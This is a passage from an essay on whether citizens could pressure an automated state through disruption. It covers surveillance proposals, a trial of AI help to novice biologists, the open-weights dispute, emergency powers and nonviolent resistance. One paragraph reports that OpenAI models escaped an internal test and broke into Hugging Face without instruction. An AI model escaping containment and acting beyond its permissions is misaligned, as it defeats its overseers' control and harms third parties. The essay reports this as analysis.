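Bostrom also expects little from reducing the number of would-be destroyers. He guesses that halving their number would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, much less than the formula above suggests, because we don't know how many attackers it would take to cause a disaster. Suppose the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would then prevent disaster in only about 7.5 percent of cases. In the others, either enough attackers would remain or there would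 never have been enough. This is a guess about a technology nobody has invented, but it suggests that a ruler couldn't become much safer by treating people well.

Bostrom therefore considers policing that could stop almost anyone from preparing an attack. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and he doesn't say whether it would be worth having overall. But he thinks waiting for a clear danger might leave only hours or days to build something that takes years. As one precaution, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system.

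The more damage citizens could do with their models, the stronger the case for surveillance that would stop them from organizing, and so from keeping leverage through disruption. A ruler who had always wanted to read everyone's messages would now have a defensible reason to do it.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Kelly's claim is hard to believe literally, since in 2015 a single airline pilot deliberately killed the 149 other people on his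 plane. But Hanson is right that no such trend has been established. The lack of a past trend is weaker evidence about AI models that can supply expertise, because lone attackers had no such help until recently.

Hanson also worries about basing policy on unlikely extremes, and thinks Bostrom should have looked harder for new dangers from stronger government. Ćirković suggests one in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He thinks totalitarian rule drives a significant share of would-be destroyers to extremes, so wider surveillance, even if well meant, could produce more of them. If surveillance stopped half of all attacks but doubled the number of people who wanted to attack, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. His main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution,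 so it illustrates his idea but isn't evidence for it. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and also wants researchers to map possible technologies so they can identify the dangerous ones in advance.

### What the evidence on biology shows

Biology probably comes closest to Bostrom's scenario, because a disease can spread without further effort from the attacker. Models do well on written tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory work also takes practical skill.

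In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners acquire that skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled producing a virus.

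The models made no significant difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Other results suggested a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced the chance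 of success, to 2.6 times. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

That low completion rate also makes the main result less reassuring. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. It is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a modest improvement.

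The trial's participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a beginner making a real attempt alone would have found the work harder. But a trained biologist might get more out of a model than these beginners did, by noticing its mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Developers have become more cautious, partly because of their own tests. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards for some new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts that used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could see this misuse because Claude runs on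 systems the company oversees, which isn't true of an open model.

Chinese developers have expressed similar concerns. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do harm, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that DeepSeek now counts chemical and biological misuse among the four main risks from its models.

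These are companies' judgments and discoveries, and they don't show how far anyone would have got. The bans show only that some people used a model in worrying ways. No comparable public trial has tested how much the models of 2026 would help a beginner in a real laboratory. The trial also didn't cover small teams, which could divide the work and correct one another's mistakes.

### The dispute over open weights

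In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. No employee had told them to. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the attack started a fight over open models, even though the OpenAI models were closed. Open models weren't far behind, so many people expected that anyone would soon be able to carry out a similar attack.

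Within days, many large technology companies had signed a letter asking the US government not to ban open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, but it opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just provided a good example. When it tried to investigate the break-in, the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open models instead. An opposition group investigating an attack by its own government could run into the same problem.

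David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the companies are repeating the gun lobby's argument that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he compares wide access to advanced AI with giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. Cold War strategists spent careers looking for a stable balance between two main nuclear powers, and he sees little hope of finding one among billions of people. Even if a balance were possible, the world might suffer terrible damage before reaching it. He adds that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his own balance-of-power proposal, which suggests that the strategy isn't reliable for other threats either.

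The comparison with guns works better for biology than for software. Buying a second gun doesn't make anyone bulletproof, but someone who finds a flaw in a program can get it repaired for everyone who installs the update. Protecting people from a new disease takes longer, because even after researchers understand it, somebody has to develop, manufacture and deliver a vaccine or treatment. Zuckerberg's exemption therefore makes sense, although Wroe is right that Zuckerberg concedes an important point by making it.

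Open Source Defense makes no such exemption and includes biochemical research among the technologies its argument covers. Its hope that wide access will remedy the harms it causes depends on the remedy arriving before those harms become irreversible. Societies have had centuries to learn to live with firearms because no single shooting could stop them from learning, but an engineered pandemic might not leave them time to adapt.

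Wroe proposes regulation by elected and accountable governments, which he distinguishes from concentrating power in a few hands. This is a good answer while such governments exist, but it is little help to people whose government has stopped answering to them, which is when they would most want leverage through disruption.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is neutral about open models and thinks it would be a mistake to fight for a ban now. He argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters but often overreact to the first small one. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and that the first deaths from an AI-assisted attack will be enough for governments to ban open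 models.

Alexander also gives the strongest argument against this view. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval between a small increase in danger and an enormous one. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the deadliness of an attack every four months. It would then take about three years to go from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly. If attempts occur at random, the chance of none in that period is 22 percent if they average one every two years, and 55 percent if they average one every five years. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and he thinks hacking alone would alarm governments in time. But a ban that followed a wave of hacking would come too late to recall a model that was also dangerous in biology.

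Some restrictions have arrived without mass deaths. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry published a draft that would restrict or ban the export of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft would cover AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and might limit the overseas use of models that officials consider world-leading. Tencent and Moonshot AI then released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba kept the weights of its latest model private. DeepSeek said it might stop releasing weights for any model at or beyond the frontier in a risky field unless its own analysis showed a margin of safety.

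This partly supports Alexander, since the moves followed smaller incidents. Ding and Anderson report that researchers had recently found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. But safety wasn't the only motive. An analyst they quote thinks the Chinese government increasingly sees advanced cyber ability as a strategic asset to keep under control. These few companies supply much of the world's stock of strong open models, so one government could greatly reduce that supply for citizens everywhere. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

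### Enough damage, but not too much

Disruption would be a tolerable source of leverage only if citizens had a capability that could hurt a ruler badly enough to win a concession, but that nobody could use to cause a catastrophe. Some cyberattacks fit this description. They damage particular organizations, technicians can usually restore the systems, and the attackers have to strike again to keep up the pressure. A contagious disease does not fit it, because the disease spreads far beyond its first victims and the deaths are irreversible.

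A ruler's indifference could make it impossible for citizens to cause enough disruption to get its attention without seriously harming themselves. Suppose a ruler ignores any attack that costs less than 2 percent of the country's output, and citizens live on payments worth 4 percent. If the ruler passes the loss on to them, an attack just large enough to get its attention will cut their income in half. An elected government would probably respond to much less damage, because it would lose votes when people suffered. So limited disruption is most feasible where citizens already have other ways to be heard.

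A pandemic would be a particularly bad way to coerce an automated state. Covid damaged economies largely because people stopped working, traveling and shopping. Machines don't fall ill, so an automated economy could keep most of its output while its citizens died. The ruler might still fear for himself and his family, but he could isolate himself better than anyone else. The ability to start a pandemic might therefore give citizens little leverage, even though it has the greatest potential for catastrophe.

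Limiting what a single attack can do isn't enough either. Bostrom points out that a technology can devastate a civilization if it makes moderate harm extremely easy, because so many people will use it. If a million people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a serious attack in a given year, there would be about 100 attacks a year. A ruler might give up a lot to reduce that number, but citizens would have to live with the attacks until the number fell.

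Developers might try to release models that can disrupt computer systems but can't help with biological weapons, and training gives them some control over this. Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI security company, told Bloomberg that leaving offensive material out of the training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae. But users can retrain an open model, and it may be hard to keep one dangerous area of knowledge out of a model that is good at science in general. The Chinese companies are also removing the cyber abilities that disruption would require. If both kinds of restriction work, citizens will have safer models but very little ability to threaten disruption.

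### Emergency powers

An attack far short of a catastrophe could also leave the ruler stronger. In a thought experiment, Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In practice, governments have used much smaller attacks to expand their powers.

On February 27, 1933, fire destroyed the chamber of the German parliament, and police arrested a young Dutchman, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside the building. Most historians think he acted alone. Hitler's government blamed a communist conspiracy, and the next day the president signed a decree suspending freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The decree remained in force until the Nazi state fell in 1945. The government already wanted to crush its opponents, and the fire mainly gave it an opportunity to do so.

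Democracies have reacted less drastically. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that lasted almost two years, and a new law then made some of the emergency powers permanent. Elections continued, and voters could still remove the government.

Japan showed more restraint after the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The group had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. The government asked an independent commission to dissolve the group under a law against subversive organizations, and in 1997 the commission refused. Parliament later passed a narrower law that let the authorities monitor the group.

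Open models could make emergency powers easier to justify, because the danger would never clearly end. After the attack in Tokyo, police could arrest Aum's leaders and search its buildings. If the attackers were strangers with downloaded models, a government could always claim that more of them remained, and nobody could disprove it. The government could also blame them for an accident, or for an attack it had carried out itself.

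Much would then depend on whether anyone could refuse the government, as the commission did in Japan. A court in an automated state might rule a decree illegal, but the ruling would matter only if whoever controlled the machines obeyed it.

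## Disruption without violence

People without jobs can disrupt a government without violence. They can occupy offices, close roads, file lawsuits or block construction near their homes. These tactics can't cause a mass-casualty disaster, and they give the public less reason for fear than violence does. But many nonviolent tactics work only because somebody needs the people who use them.

### What the unemployed could disrupt

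In their 1977 book *Poor People's Movements*, Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor Americans make gains through mass defiance rather than through the regular political system. Institutions rely on people following routines, such as paying rent or waiting quietly for an official's decision. If enough people stop, institutions can't function, and their leaders have to punish those people or offer them something. In an interview with Global Dialogue, a sociology magazine, Piven describes this as withdrawing cooperation from a system in which people depend on one another. Her example is domestic workers. If they stay home, their employers may be unable to go to work.

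A strike works by withdrawing labor, and it isn't obvious what people without work could withdraw. Piven and Cloward's best answer is in *The unemployed workers' movement*, their chapter on the Great Depression. Jobless people crowded into city relief offices and refused to leave until they got help, and neighbors carried evicted families' furniture back indoors. Cities paid out more relief to restore order, ran short of money and appealed to Washington. In May 1933 Congress provided $500 million in relief grants to the states.

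This is the closest precedent for citizens whose labor nobody needs, but Congress was under other pressure besides the protests. About a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and those people could vote and had just helped elect a new president. Piven and Cloward thought disruption worked best when politicians feared losing their voters. A ruler who doesn't face elections would have less reason to respond.

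Their most disputed claim is that organizers wasted the movement's power by building formal organizations, which drew people away from protest and into lobbying. Dissent's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* criticizes this preference for disruption over organization. It points out that Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, a serious defeat for unions, in response to the largest strike wave in American history. Disruption can provoke a backlash, which a movement with no lasting organization would probably struggle to resist.

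In 1966 Piven and Cloward proposed a form of disruption that didn't require a job. Phenomenal World's *The Weight of Movements* (2020) recounts their argument that the welfare system would be overwhelmed if everyone entitled to benefits claimed them. They hoped the crisis would lead to a guaranteed income. The welfare rolls grew quickly over the next few years, but Congress never passed a general guaranteed income. The tactic would be weaker against an automated state, because software could process any number of claims. The payments would still cost money, but a ruler who didn't want to make them could tighten the eligibility rules.

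### Whether peaceful campaigns do better

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth (2008), is the best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent movements. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. To count as a success, a campaign had to achieve its stated aim within two years of ending and have a discernible effect on the outcome.

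Nearly all these campaigns aimed to bring down a regime, expel an occupier or create a new state. Stephan and Chenoweth left out major social and economic campaigns, such as the American civil rights movement. Their figures therefore don't measure how often a movement wins something like a basic income from a ruler who stays in power.

Stephan and Chenoweth think peaceful campaigns do better mainly because more people are willing to join them, and because a government that attacks unarmed people loses support. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent methods to produce more of these defections, but found no significant effect. So peaceful campaigns may have an advantage that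 doesn't depend on winning over soldiers, though they would still lose a great deal if machines replaced the soldiers.

Rulers also depend on people outside the security forces. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) gives the example of white business owners in South Africa, many of whom came to support the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Those owners needed Black workers and customers, but the owners of an automated economy might not need workers or customers.

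### The missing failures

Like the counts of insurgencies, Stephan and Chenoweth's list probably misses movements that the state stopped early, especially peaceful ones, which leave less of a record. They call this the major limitation of their study. They asked experts to suggest missing cases, but the experts may not have heard of these movements either.

In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) tested how much such gaps could matter. He cites an earlier critic, Fabrice Lehoucq, who identified 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the data omitted some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. Dworschak reran the main statistical analysis from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book with additional failed nonviolent campaigns. On average, adding one was enough to overturn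 the result. He concludes only that this evidence can't establish an advantage for civil resistance, not that civil resistance fails.

Deciding which campaigns are nonviolent is also difficult. About 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's 2020 data had a violent wing. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, Anisin (2020) treated unarmed violence as a separate category and added missing cases going back to 1800. He put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48 percent, only slightly below the original figure.

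Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in a working paper, *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They say the 2011 book misreported some results in ways that favored nonviolence, and that reasonable changes to the analysis weaken others. They conclude that the data don't clearly support a large advantage for nonviolence, but they also find no evidence that it backfires.

Some of the disputed tests compare campaigns with similar numbers of participants. If nonviolence works by attracting more people, these comparisons leave out part of its benefit. I think the two-to-one advantage is too uncertain to rely on, but the record doesn't support the common assumption that violence works better.

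### Why success has become rarer

Nonviolent and violent campaigns both fail more often now. Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded as much as 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent after 2010. The success rate of violent campaigns fell to 8 percent. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 percent after 2010.

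In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements, which had become smaller, relied too much on marches and social media, and more often tolerated violent fringes. In a 2025 talk, *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth put much more weight on what governments had learned. Rulers now pay off insiders, purge people they suspect of disloyalty, and divide the security forces so that if one unit defects, the others don't follow.

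The talk also covered movements with more limited aims, such as higher wages or environmental protection, which are closer to what citizens would want from an automated state. In data that Chenoweth and Sooyeon Kang had not yet published, these movements were losing more often and winning fewer partial concessions. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the web page of Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that movements demanding democracy have lost about 90 percent of the time since 2010. This is bleaker than the 34 percent figure, but it probably covers a narrower group of movements.

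### What each tactic needs

Nonviolent tactics would not all lose their force at the same time. The table sorts them by what they need in order to work.

| Tactic | What it needs | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | An employer or state that needs the work | Loses most of its force |
| Tax refusal | A state that needs citizens' taxes | Loses most of its force if machines produce the revenue |
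| Consumer boycott | Companies that need citizens' spending | Weaker if companies sell mainly to the state or one another |
| Blockade or occupation | Police who hesitate to remove people | Still possible, but only if whoever controls the machines holds back |
| Lawsuit | Independent courts that the government obeys | Still works while such courts exist |
| Refusal of building permission | A legal say over land use | Still works while the law gives people that say |

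Some of the most effective tactics are also the ones automation would weaken most. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than massive demonstrations do. In February 2020, for instance, striking hospital workers in Hong Kong got the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints with mainland China. They had this leverage because the city needed nurses during an epidemic.

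Protesters can impose costs with a blockade even if nobody needs their labor. In February 2020, Mohawk protesters blocked a main railway line in Ontario to support Indigenous chiefs who opposed a gas pipeline across the country. Canada's largest railway shut down its eastern network, and the police waited more than two weeks before clearing the line. The federal and provincial governments later signed an agreement with the chiefs on land rights, but the company finished the pipeline. A few people were able to impose large costs without damaging anything because the government was reluctant to use force against them.

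The tactics that would survive automation therefore depend on a government that still respects some limits. They could help citizens defend their rights in a functioning democracy, but would be much less useful for winning rights back from a ruler who ignored the courts.

### Refusing to have a data center next door

Opposition to data centers in the United States is a current example of leverage that doesn't depend on work. Companies need land, electricity and usually official approval to build, and residents can object whether or not anyone employs them. A note published with *The Weight of the Poor*, Piven and Cloward's 1966 essay in The Nation, includes a later argument that local protests win only by threatening centers of power that may be far away. Residents can oppose a data center at a town meeting even when the industry behind it is based elsewhere.

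Most of the figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years and found 142 opposition groups in 24 states. It counted $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026 alone. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months. Lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first.

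These totals overstate the opposition's power because they combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed. In the first report, just $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. If a $10 billion data center would earn $1 billion a year, a one-year delay would cost its owner roughly $1 billion, but the total would include the full $10 billion. Opposition is also only one cause of delay. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 may be late, partly because of power shortages and trouble getting permits.

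As a bargaining tactic, though, refusing permission for data centers avoids several weaknesses of sabotage. The threat is credible because many residents would rather not have a data center nearby. A town council can negotiate on their behalf, and a company that reaches a deal gets a building it wants, not just relief from attacks. Companies have already made some concessions. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers wouldn't raise residents' bills.

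Residents' demands are mostly about those bills, water, noise, property values and green space. To win a national basic income with the same leverage, hundreds of groups would have to hold out for it together. A company needs only some of them to settle, and a town that settles for a new school or lower taxes gets the whole benefit. Companies can also build in countries where residents have no say.

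### What happens once the data centers are built

Residents usually lose their strongest leverage when a data center opens, because a town can't easily withdraw permission it has already given. They can still oppose an expansion or sue over noise and water, but the owner can often install better chips in the same building without asking them. Data Center Watch counts planned projects, so its figures don't measure how much influence residents keep after a data center opens.

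Leverage could arguably grow after data centers are built. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that a foreign mining company has a strong bargaining position before it invests, since it can still go elsewhere. Once it has dug the mine, the host government can demand a larger share. A state could likewise raise taxes on data centers that are too expensive to abandon, though their owners might move some of the computing abroad.

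But that leverage would belong to the government, and citizens would share in it only if the government answered to them. A ruler who owned the data centers would have no one to bargain with. Residents who want something lasting in return for their consent would do better to get it before construction, in a law or contract that an independent court can enforce.

### What open models could add

Open models could help citizens use their remaining leverage without giving anyone more power to destroy. In Borretti's formula, they would help with coordination. A residents' group could use one to read a thousand-page planning application, draft an objection and translate it for neighbors. An opposition movement could use one to prepare legal petitions or organize evidence of abuses.

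A movement would keep its plans most private by running its AI model on its own computer. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), a report on a workshop of activists, researchers and technologists, recommends that movements own or control their AI systems as far as possible. A local model would also keep working during an internet shutdown. But it wouldn't hide who meets whom or protect a phone the police have already hacked.

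Chenoweth's 2025 talk describes how a group used AI to expose fraud in Russia's 2018 local elections. The group trained software to recognize the movements people make when they put a ballot in a box, then searched polling station footage for anything unusual. It found hundreds of cases of people stuffing boxes with pre-marked ballots. No team of volunteers could have watched that much video. But exposing the fraud didn't weaken the government's hold on power.

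AI could also weaken movements. Chenoweth and colleagues warn that models invent facts and flatter their users, which could be deadly for activists planning a risky protest. Organizers learn their skills partly by doing routine work, so a movement that automates that work may train fewer organizers. Chenoweth and colleagues also ask whether activists should send legislators AI-generated messages falsely presented as coming from constituents. If they did, officials would have good reason to ignore real messages too, and citizens would lose one of the few peaceful ways to show how many of them are angry.

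The evidence so far consists mostly of examples and activists' impressions. Some organizers in the workshop report were surprised that people responded well to chatbots even when they knew they weren't talking to a person, but that doesn't show that the chatbots helped a movement win anything. Governments are also using AI against movements, so even a useful tool might leave citizens no better off. Chenoweth and colleagues planned to rigorously evaluate the most promising tools in the fall and winter of 2026.
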